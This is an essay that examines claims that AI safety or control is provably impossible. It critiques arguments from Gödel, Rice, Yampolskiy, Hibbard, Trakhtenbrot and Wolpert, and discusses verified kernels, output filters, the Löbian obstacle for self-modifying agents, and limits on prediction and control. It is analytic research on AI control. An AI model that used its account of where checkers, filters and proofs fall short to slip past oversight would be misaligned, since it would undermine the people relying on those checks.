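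Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, infer from Gödel's theorem that full alignment is impossible. They argue that a general AI will meet statements it can't prove, will have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, and may then act unpredictably. Their journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), adds a proof based on the halting problem, though it still allows "some degree of soft controllability". The inference from Gödel's theorem is invalid, because a program that spends an hour on a question and then reports "unknown" is predictable even when the answer can't be proved. The theorem shows that some safe designs can't be proved safe in a given formal system, but a designer who meets one can choose another design.

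However, a chosen program may change. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether a program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. Under certain conditions, whether they match is a property of what the original program does, so Rice's theorem applies again and no algorithm can decide it for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

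That conclusion goes further than the proof, which again concerns all programs at once. The cat-recognising network could keep learning forever and still give only numbers from 0 to 1, as long as the rule by which it changes leaves its last step alone. A designer who wants a lasting guarantee has to prove something about both the first version of a system and the rule by which it changes. This is harder than checking a fixed program, but Rice's theorem does not make it impossible.

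### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws on much more than computability. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people can at best hope for safer AI, never AI that is 100% safe. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" and argues that safer AI is not enough where extinction is possible.

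It distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

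Yampolskiy offers a proof against explicit control in which someone gives a machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, because some orders contradict themselves, but it has no bearing on whether the machine would cause harm. A machine that replied "that order makes no sense" would hurt nobody, and Yampolskiy agrees that a machine that follows orders exactly is not desirable.

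Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is about values. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and replies that these improved people would not be us, so their wishes could threaten us. The paper treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes, each giving up some control for safety or some safety for control. It illustrates the trade-off with sketched curves but does not derive them. These arguments do not rule out a good compromise, and Yampolskiy writes that a system at some balance point could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk.

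Much of the remaining support consists of quotations, first long lists of researchers' opinions on both sides and then results from other fields. Yampolskiy admits to being "forced to cherry-pick quotes". Some of the quoted results are real theorems, but their relevance has to be argued separately. In one quoted passage, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby explains why a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat that kept a room at exactly the right temperature would receive no error signal to respond to. Thermostats still keep rooms comfortable, so a proof that a regulator can't be perfect doesn't show that it can't be good enough.

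Yampolskiy's spoken case relies more on analogy. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks a podcast interview down into numbered premises, which compare permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. On his account, control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. The comparison is weak, because known laws of physics forbid perpetual motion machines, while no known law requires every complex program to have a fatal bug. The point about bugs is stronger as a generalisation from experience. Even so, safety requires only that bugs never combine to cause an irreversible disaster, which is possible in software that has some bugs.

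An older kind of argument is meant to prove impossibility from definitions alone. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, defines a superintelligence as more intelligent than any human and assumes that only something at least as intelligent could limit it, from which it follows that no human could. Rudnick acknowledges that a fungus can control the movements of an ant, even though the ant is more intelligent, and responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences. The restricted premise assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove.

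### Whether "not certain" means "not good enough"

Even if all these arguments worked and nobody could ever be certain that a superintelligence was safe, it would not follow that building one must turn out badly, or even that the risk would be unacceptable. On the scale where a best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a 99.9% chance of the best and a 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.999, a thousandth less than a guarantee of the best.

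The result changes if failure could be worse than extinction. If the 0.1% chance were of a future worth −10,000, the same gamble would be worth about −9. Cutting the chance of failure to one in a million would raise it to 0.99. Giving terrible futures this much weight therefore requires a much smaller risk, but not zero risk. Certainty is required only if any chance of disaster is unacceptable. That standard would also rule out opening a phone app, since even that carries some chance of disaster. It would not clearly favour leaving superintelligence unbuilt either, since a world without it can also end in disaster.

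In their 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist, and that in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. That would be nearly as good as certainty if it applied to the particular machine someone wanted to build, but a method that errs on a tiny share of all programs may still be wrong about that machine. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and a set of self-referential ones, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction came from programs designed to defeat the checker and was not typical of random ones. A superintelligence is not a random program, and if its training or its own choices favoured behaviour that passes the check, a low average error rate would be weak evidence that the check was right about it.

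Asking only for approximate probabilities doesn't remove the gap either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider checkers that always halt and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth. For each such checker, there is a program that can be proven to halt with at least 99% probability, yet the checker never gives an answer about it.

The length of the future is a stronger reason for Yampolskiy's worry than the theorems are. A system with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of fatal failure each year has a 99% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years, and almost no chance of lasting a million. To keep the total risk small over a very long future, the yearly risk has to keep falling. For example, if the risk were 0.5% in the first century and halved each century after that, the total would never exceed 1%.

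In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says a proof of impossibility would have to show that no AI could go through many rounds of self-modification with goals known to be stable and a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Rice's theorem can't show this, because it doesn't involve probabilities or single out any particular design.

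## The argument that real machines are finite, and what it leaves unsolved

The impossibility theorems are about programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Hibbard argued in 2014 that this removes the logical problem. Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can hold at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, so a machine and everything around it can be in only finitely many states. In Hibbard's models, an AI system runs for a limited number of time steps, and at each step it picks one action from a finite list and receives one observation from another. The probabilities and values it computes also come from a finite set, because a finite memory can't hold numbers with endless decimals.

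Hibbard concludes that a program could solve the halting problem for every machine in such a world, and that there is a logical theory of these machines that never proves a contradiction and leaves no statement undecided.

### Why a finite machine must halt or repeat

The three-bit machine that must stop within eight steps or loop forever is one case of a general rule. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, and if its next state depends only on its present one, it must stop within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps or loop forever. A machine still running after 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps has been through 2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state has occurred twice. The machine does the same thing after the second occurrence as it did after the first, so it keeps repeating the same sequence of states.

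The same method works for safety. A checker runs a copy of the machine for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and watches for a forbidden state, such as one in which the safe is open. If none has occurred by then, none ever will. The checker needs room for the copy and for a counter of about *n* bits, so it needs only about twice the machine's own memory, but the check may take far longer than anyone can wait.

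Turing's argument still sets a limit on the checker's size. The program Contrary, which runs a checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, has to contain the checker. If a checker for all *n*-bit machines fitted inside an *n*-bit machine with a little room to spare, Contrary would fit too, and the checker would be wrong about it. A checker therefore has to be larger than the machines it checks. Melo and colleagues object that each computer would need a much bigger one to check it, and so on without end. But twice the memory is enough, and the checker is a simple program that a person could prove correct once.

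The proof assumes that nothing outside changes the machine. A lift controller with only a few bits of memory might return to the same state thousands of times a day, but it isn't stuck in a loop, because people keep pressing buttons. To apply the proof to the lift, we have to include the people and whatever influences them in the state. For an AI system acting in the open world, *n* is then the number of bits needed to describe the computer and every part of the world that can affect it. Hibbard's models also allow for chance, in which case a checker can trace every change of state with nonzero probability and find out whether any chain of them leads to a forbidden state.

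The limit on size also depends on an assumption about cosmology. Lloyd's figure grows as the universe ages, and in a book that develops the argument, Hibbard allows 10<sup>124</sup> bits for the next trillion years. If dark energy fades enough to remove the limit on reachable galaxies, a machine might keep adding memory forever, and the argument would hold only up to some chosen date.

### A theory that decides every statement

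Hibbard's complete theory works by expanding general statements into lists. His book gives the example of an arithmetic with only three numbers, 0, 1 and 2, in which counting returns to 0 after 2, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. In this arithmetic, "every number has a partner that brings the sum to 0" means that 0 has a partner, 1 has a partner and 2 has a partner. "1 has a partner" means that 1 + 0 = 0, or 1 + 1 = 0, or 1 + 2 = 0. The whole statement becomes nine sums, which anyone can look up in the addition table. It is true because 0 is its own partner, and 1 and 2 are each other's.

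Any statement about a finite collection expands in this way, so a program can always check whether it is true. Goldbach's conjecture is about infinitely many even numbers, so it expands this way only if it is restricted to even numbers that fit in a given memory.

### Whether a machine can trust its successor

Hibbard thinks that finiteness also removes an obstacle to self-improvement described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013). The paper considers an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. One possible action is to build a better agent, which may build a better one in turn. The child would hardly be an improvement if the parent could work out everything it would ever do, so the parent needs a general assurance that whatever the child proves is true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this requirement the Vingean principle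 in *Understanding Trust*. The parent can't predict the child's actions, so its trust has to come from abstract reasoning about the child's properties.

Löb's theorem makes this assurance hard to get. The theorem applies to any formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. If T can prove "if *f* is provable in T, then *f* is true", then T can prove *f* itself.

Suppose the parent and the child both reason in T. For each action the child might take, the parent has to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that T can prove safe anyway. An assurance about everything the child might prove would have to cover false statements such as 0 = 1. T would then prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. From there T could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

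The parent can give a general assurance only for a child that reasons in a weaker system than its own, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

Hibbard replies that the claim "this system never proves a contradiction" is about all possible proofs, which are infinite in number. A theory of a finite world can't express that claim, so Gödel's and Löb's arguments don't carry over to it in any obvious way. Everything the parent needs to know about its child concerns a finite machine in a finite world, and the theory of such things is consistent.

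This removes the threat of contradiction, but the parent still has to establish that the child is safe. Expanding the statement into a list always works in principle, but Hibbard grants that a real agent may lack the memory and time to do it. The agent would then have to search for shorter proofs, which it might not find. If it used ordinary arithmetic to keep them short, it would face Löb's theorem again, because a version of that theorem also applies to reasoners with limited memory and time.

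Giving up the demand for proof may be a better way round the obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain expected-value maximisers never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that agents' rewards depend only on how they behave, not on how they think, and that an agent's choices on different occasions don't work against each other. Demski and colleagues call the results preliminary and complain that one relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

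### Machines that have to stop

Melo and colleagues would rather build finiteness into the design than rely on the limited size of the universe. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications on each input, so it always finishes. Running the network in a loop removes that guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which may never come, so engineers cap the number of pieces. Even with that cap, an agent program that calls the model repeatedly may never stop.

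One proposal is a counter for the whole system that forces its output to a final value after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, the system could be guaranteed to end in one of about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to study individually. If every run is certain to end, a judge program can inspect each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default, so the filtered system can't return an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network does.

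A limit on the number of steps has to be low to be useful. Melo and colleagues suggest something like 2<sup>80</sup> steps and contrast this with 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, the number of states a one-million-bit memory can have. At a trillion steps per second, the first would take about 38,000 years and the second more than 10<sup>300,000</sup> years.

They also stress that a system certain to halt is not necessarily aligned. It could do harm before it stops. The design is better suited to a system that answers questions, which can stop after each answer. A system that looks after a civilisation for a billion years would need someone or something to restart it, and the counter doesn't cover the loop formed by the system and its restarter.

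### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies to this proposal with a theorem from 1950. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. First-order logic is the language of "and", "or", "not", "for every thing" and "for some thing". A structure is a collection of things with relations between them, such as a set of cities and the roads that join them.

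The proof turns a computation into a table. For any Turing machine M, a logician can write a statement that describes a finished run of M, with one row of the table for each moment:

- The top row shows the tape at the start.
- Each later row follows from the row above by M's rules.
- Some row shows M in its halting state.

If M halts, the record of its run is a finite table that fits this description; otherwise, no finite table fits. The statement "this is not a finished run of M" is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if M runs forever. A program that could recognise such truths would solve the halting problem.

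Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations. Exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed system is safe, but no algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems. He concludes that finiteness does not remove this limit, because a system that modifies itself may turn into any other finite system.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow if there is a limit on size. The table needs a row for every step that M takes, so the proof uses tables of every length. If the universe can hold at most *N* bits, there are only finitely many systems, and a checker could in principle go through them one at a time. Gumbau Mezquita discusses verifiers that cover all systems up to size *n*, but then lets *n* take every value, which a finite universe rules out.

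The same reply works against his theorem on self-modification, which uses Rice's theorem and so also assumes unlimited memory. In a finite machine that can rewrite itself, the program shares memory with the data, so a rewritten program is just another state of the machine. Suppose a machine has 8 bits of program and 8 bits of data. It has only 65,536 states however it rewrites its program, so a check that runs for 65,536 steps covers every version it will ever become. If the machine can acquire new hardware, the designer has to count the extra memory from the start.

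### The cost of listing states

Checking a finite machine is therefore logically possible. But 65,536 is a very small number of states, and the method becomes useless long before a machine reaches a realistic size.

Lloyd calculates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> operations so far, or about 2<sup>399</sup>. Listing every state of a 400-bit machine would exceed that limit, because it would take 2<sup>400</sup> operations at one per state. Four hundred bits is 50 bytes, enough to store a short sentence. On Lloyd's generous estimate, all the computers built by about 2001 could together have listed the states of a machine with about 103 bits.

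More computing power hardly helps, because each extra bit doubles the number of states. A civilisation with a trillion trillion times Lloyd's total could handle only about 80 more bits. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has nearly 70 billion bits, even without counting its surroundings. Hibbard's complete theory has the same problem, since a statement about every state of a 400-bit machine expands into a list with 2<sup>400</sup> entries. He accepts this and suggests that equations and procedures could replace the lists.

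Some machines are quick to check because they soon halt or repeat. For others, there may be a faster method than going through the states. Whether a fast method could work for all machines is a question in complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size, *n*. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in fewer steps than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in PSPACE.

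It is PSPACE-hard to determine whether an *n*-bit machine with a short program will ever reach a forbidden state. Gumbau Mezquita's paper also concludes that checking one fixed system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, but it makes two mistakes about what this implies. One is to describe the difficulty as an explosion of memory, when the explosion is in time. Problems in PSPACE need only modest memory by definition, and the checker that runs a copy of the machine alongside a counter is an example.

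The other mistake is about how large that explosion must be. The paper claims that, if P and PSPACE are different, some specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential, such as 2<sup>√*n*</sup>. For *n* = 400, 2<sup>√*n*</sup> is about a million, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is the impossible number above. Nobody knows a method that checks every *n*-bit machine in about 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps, but the assumption doesn't exclude one.

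### A hardness assumption that failed in 2026

Until October 2026, someone defending the stronger claim could have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It is about a problem called 3-SAT. For example, a host is deciding which of *n* people to invite to a party and has a list of conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". The problem is whether any guest list satisfies every condition. Trying all the lists takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed positive number *c*.

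A machine can go through all the guest lists with an *n*-bit counter and open the safe if it finds a list that works. Anyone who can tell whether that machine will ever open the safe can solve the party problem, so under the hypothesis some machines would take exponential time to check.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm takes about 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so no value of *c* satisfies the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own refutation a day later. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler proofs by 28 October, and Cook reported another simplification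 a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Many arguments that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, which must also be false if the hypothesis is. One such problem is finding *k* people who all know one another in a group of *n*. The obvious method takes about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps, and the hypothesis implied that no method could do much better for large *k*. That argument no longer holds, and neither does the argument that checking machines takes exponential time. As Fortnow points out, the problems may still be as hard as people thought, but someone would have to show it another way.

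PSPACE-hardness is unaffected, because it only compares problems with one another. Whether P equals NP also remains unknown. NP is the class of problems, including 3-SAT, whose solutions are quick to check. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm yields no new results for other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and is far from a sub-exponential method for all of NP.

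It also doesn't save any time in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from OpenAI's paper how large a problem must be before its algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The best version needs at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses (the people and conditions in the party example). The observable universe can store only about 2<sup>399</sup> bits, too few to write such a problem down. The refutation weakens a theoretical reason for thinking that checking must take exponential time, but so far it provides no faster way to check a real machine.

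### Short proofs about large machines

Engineers who verify real systems avoid listing the states by looking for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every step.

Consider a machine whose memory holds a single 400-bit number, which starts at 0. At each step, someone outside chooses whether the machine adds 2 to the number or triples it. The machine then drops any bits that no longer fit. The safe opens if the number is ever 7. The machine has 2<sup>400</sup> possible states, but a short argument shows that the safe stays shut, because the number is always even:

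- The starting number, 0, is even.
- Adding 2 to an even number, or tripling it, gives another even number.
- Dropping the extra bits subtracts a multiple of 2<sup>400</sup>, which is even too.
- 7 is odd.

The argument works for any sequence of choices, so it doesn't require a list of the states of the person who makes them. This matters because checking every state is most hopeless when the person's surroundings count as part of the state.

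The hard part is finding the invariant. The designer wants to know that the number is never 7, but that statement is too weak for a step-by-step proof, because the machine could move from 5 to 7. The stronger statement "the number is even" works. Some safe machines may have no short proof of safety. If every safe *n*-bit machine had a proof that was short and quick to check, NP would equal PSPACE, which most complexity theorists doubt. But as with the impossibility theorems, a designer can choose a machine that has such a proof.

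Engineers have done this for software that people use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as specified. A kernel controls memory and keeps programs from interfering with one another. One of the invariants was that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. A computer checked every step of the proof, which had taken about 20 person-years.

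AI is changing how much labour a proof requires, so the labour spent on those 8,700 lines may not put larger systems out of reach. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model that solve 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science, fewer than a tenth of the problems the model received. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that several of the proofs were already in Lean, a language in which a small program checks each step. They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem in the study of approximate algorithms. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Eleven days later the company posted a paper on it, with the result formalised in Lean.

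The same kind of checker can verify proofs that software is safe. The user doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any step that breaks the rules. This matters if the AI is more capable than the people who rely on it.

It is less clear that AI could find a useful proof about a system like itself. Klein and colleagues designed seL4 with verification in mind and gave it a precise specification. A large neural network gets its behaviour from training, and its designers may not know of any invariant that would rule out harm. They could put a simple verified program around the network, like the filter Melo and colleagues propose, but the proof would cover only the outputs the filter can recognise as harmful.

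### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a machine shows that the machine has a specified property if the proof's model of the world is accurate. People still have to decide whether the model is accurate and whether that property is the one they want.

Even in pure mathematics, someone has to read what a computer has checked. Szeider examined OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses a refutation of the hypothesis, though with a somewhat slower algorithm than the one in the paper. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* examines a proof from May 2026, for which the company Logical Intelligence used its AI system to translate into Lean a paper by ChatGPT refuting a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The translation took less than a week. It proved that the refutation follows from a deep theorem of number theory, which the Lean code assumed without proof. The Lean theorem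 was correct, but a reader told only that "the paper has been checked" would have thought that the computer had checked more than it had.

Safety is a harder property to write down. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, reports 454 machine-checked theorems about software that applies a policy to every action an AI system takes. McCann, who works for a company that develops such software, warns that the theorems do not show whether the policy is right, and that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. For example, a proof that an AI system never sends a message without a person's approval would not rule out a misleading message that the person approves.

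A narrow property of this kind may still be very valuable if it rules out one way a disaster could happen. Proving that a system will bring about a best feasible future would require a definition of that future precise enough for a computer to use, and nobody has one.

The model of the world can also be wrong. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory the kernel was meant to keep private. No proof about C code could have ruled this out, because the fault was in the hardware. If its assumptions hold, the seL4 proof still rules out whole classes of common programming errors, which testing could not do.

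For an AI system that acts in the open world, the assumptions cover far more than a processor. Hibbard notes that such a system must learn its model of the world from a limited history of observations, and that its memory may become corrupted. He argues that its proofs about the world are therefore "no more reliable than statistical calculations". This slightly overstates the problem, since a proof can remove errors of reasoning and leave only errors in the assumptions. But if designers think there is a 2% chance that their model is wrong in a way that matters, a flawless proof can't by itself justify more than 98% confidence in the outcome. Better knowledge of the world could raise that limit, but more proofs from the same model would not.

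## The case that an agent inside the world cannot steer it perfectly

Designers could put more confidence in a proof of safety if they knew more about the world, but an agent can know only so much about a world that contains it. The physicist David Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* proves that no computer can correctly predict every aspect of every physical system in advance. The same argument rules out an infallible general-purpose control device, one that could set any feature of the world to whatever value its user chose.

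Perfect control covers only the features of the world that matter, so Wolpert's result counts against it only if people care about the features that escape control.

### A lamp that does the opposite

Suppose a computer must display "on" or "off" by 11 o'clock to predict whether a lamp will be on at noon. An engineer has connected the display to the lamp's switch so that "on" turns the lamp off and "off" turns it on. Either prediction will be wrong. More speed or memory would not help, nor would complete knowledge of the wiring, which would only let the computer work out that both answers will be false.

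The lamp behaves like Contrary, the program that defeats any halting checker, but the lamp doesn't need unlimited memory. The display and the lamp have only two states each, so the fact that real machines are finite doesn't remove the problem. A second computer could easily predict the lamp, as long as its prediction didn't affect the switch.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives a version that needs no special wiring. Take every state that a deterministic universe could be in at 11 o'clock with the display showing "yes". The laws of physics turn each of these into some state at noon. Call the set of those noon states H, and ask the computer whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If the display shows "yes", the universe is heading for a state in H, so the answer is wrong. If the display shows "no", the universe will be outside H, so the answer is wrong again.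 (This assumes that two different states never turn into the same one, as in the basic laws of classical physics.)

Wolpert's result holds in a finite universe with no chaos or quantum effects. It also holds for computers more powerful than any Turing machine, and even if someone puts the correct answer into the computer's memory beforehand. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore predict the whole future. Wolpert concludes that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts, even if that universe were deterministic.

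A forecast that affects its own outcome can still be right, unless something makes the outcome the opposite of what was forecast. If the engineer had wired the lamp to agree with the display, either answer would have been correct. Wolpert points out that engineers routinely build controllers that allow for the effects of their own predictions.

Wolpert counts a device as controlling a feature only if it can force the feature to take a chosen value and correctly report that it has done so. A device therefore can't control anything it can't predict. One feature that no device can control in this sense is its own report. A heating system may keep a room at exactly the right temperature, but its display can't correctly answer whether it is showing "no", because both "yes" and "no" would be wrong.

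Wolpert grants that such limits are often irrelevant, because people want to predict or control particular features, not all of them. For any single feature, the theory allows for a device that predicts it correctly. This is only mildly reassuring, because a device that is right by accident still meets the definition, and the definition doesn't include a way to build one. Still, a civilisation would lose very little if its AI could not predict a lamp built to do the opposite of whatever the AI predicts.

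### Two devices that predict each other

The limits matter more when an agent has to predict another predictor. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes two people, Bob and Alice, who must answer questions about each other at the same moment. Bob is asked whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob is not thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if their answers differ, so they can't both be right.

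It follows that two devices cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other if each can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. In a group of such devices, at most one can infallibly predict all the rest. Adding a second device to cover the first one's failures doesn't remove the limit, because the pair counts as a single device that also cannot predict everything.

All of this concerns guarantees, and much of it no longer applies if a high probability of success is enough. Wolpert constructs two devices that satisfy the same condition yet predict each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect. This is possible because the combinations of settings that cause errors can be very rare.

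A strong limit returns if the devices' settings are random and independent of each other. Wolpert scores accuracy so that 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. If each device has two equally likely settings, the product of their scores is at most ¼. Both can score ½, for example, by always being right about one of their two questions and guessing the other, which makes them right three times out of four. The two scores also can't add up to more than 1 in this case, so if one device is always right, the other does no better than chance.

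### An experiment with a deadline

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, August 2026) gives a design for a laboratory version of the defiant lamp. A single photon enters an interferometer, which splits its path in two and then rejoins the paths. An adjustable setting, the phase, determines which of two detectors the photon reaches. A program receives a complete description of the experiment and must predict by a fixed deadline which detector will click. A controller then reads the prediction and chooses the phase that sends the photon to the other detector.

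The description has to include the controller's plan to run the predictor on that same description. This doesn't require an infinite regress, because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that a program can have access to its own complete text.

Wani and colleagues also calculate that if the predictor's code is *k* bits long and always finishes within τ(*k*) steps, the controller can act by a time *t*<sub>0</sub> that exceeds τ(*k*) only by an amount polynomial in *k*. Defeating a predictor therefore takes little more computation than running it. The circuit for the experiment needs roughly *t*<sub>0</sub> log *t*<sub>0</sub> layers of operations and *t*<sub>0</sub> bits of working space. For *t*<sub>0</sub> of a million steps, that is about 20 million layers, ignoring constant factors.

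Answering at random doesn't help the predictor, because the controller reads whatever answer comes out. The contradiction doesn't rely on quantum uncertainty either. Imperfect interference in a real interferometer would make the predictor look slightly better, because it would occasionally send the photon to the wrong detector and make the forecast right by luck.

Wani and colleagues stress that the limit applies only to the worst case, and that a predictor may be highly accurate on the vast majority of ordinary experiments. As a remedy, they propose a "Gödel-safe architecture", which prevents a description of the current run from passing through the predictor to a control that affects that run's result. Controllers may still respond to sensors, and forecasts may still guide later runs. Existing systems for correcting errors in quantum computers work this way. The drawback is that a controller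 can't speed itself up by inspecting its own instructions as it runs.

An AI that gives people advice would lose most of its value if it used this remedy, since people want forecasts they can act on. But it can often give conditional forecasts, such as "the town will flood unless you build a wall," which remains true after people build the wall. The lamp's problem would recur only with someone determined to falsify every forecast.

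### How much information control takes

Wolpert's theorems prove that some failures are unavoidable, but not how large they must be. W. Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist whose argument about regulators Yampolskiy quotes, provided a way to measure them in the 1950s with his law of requisite variety. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces.

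Suppose a dial has 12 positions and a disturbance moves it forward from position 0 by 0 to 11 places. A regulator sees the disturbance and can turn the dial back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. It can leave the dial at position 0 after the four smallest disturbances, at position 4 after the next four and at position 8 after the four largest. It can't reduce the number of final positions below three, because each response brings the dial to a given position after only one of the 12 disturbances, so four responses can do so after at most four. To bring the dial to the same position every time, the regulator needs 12 responses.

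The law assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different results. This assumption fails for a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom wherever it starts and so needs no regulator.

A regulator also has to find out which disturbance it faces. Hugo Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much this knowledge can achieve. (Lloyd is the physicist who estimated the computing capacity of the universe.) They measure disorder by the entropy *H*, which for a system with possible states *x* is −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*) bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has none. The theorem is

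Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*(*X*;*C*).

The left side is the entropy that a controller removes when it can observe the system. Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is the most it could remove without observing the system, and *I*(*X*;*C*) is the information it gathers about the system, in bits. The controller can therefore remove at most one more bit of entropy for each bit of information it gathers.

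The reason is that a controller's measurement reduces its uncertainty by *I*(*X*;*C*) on average, and the action it then chooses can remove at most Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> more. Anyone who hasn't seen the measurement is left with at least as much uncertainty as the controller. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a fuller paper by the same two researchers, specifies that Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> must be the best result from any starting condition, because acting without a measurement may work better in some conditions than in others.

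For example, a coin in a closed box is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can only turn it over or leave it alone.

| What the controller knows | Information gathered | Chance of heads afterwards | Disorder removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| A sensor reading that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Which side is up | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |

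If the controller had a button that left the coin heads up whichever way it started, it could remove the whole bit without looking. That would erase a bit, so Landauer's limit would apply.

With a hundred such coins, a controller that can examine only sixty leaves at least 40 bits of disorder. An agent that occupies a small part of the universe is limited in the same way. It can't gather more information at one time than its memory can hold, which is far less than a full description of everything else. It therefore can't achieve the goal that Tegmark describes, which specifies a place for every particle. A goal such as a mild climate requires much less information because it leaves nearly all the details unspecified.

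### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A forecast can also fail when nothing is working against it. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error δ becomes about δ*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup> after time *t*, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If a forecast is useless once its error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring ten times more precisely divides the error δ by ten and lengthens the forecast by ln 10 / λ, however precise the measurement already was. If errors double every day, that is 3.3 more days. A thousandfold improvement adds about ten days, and a millionfold improvement only about twenty.

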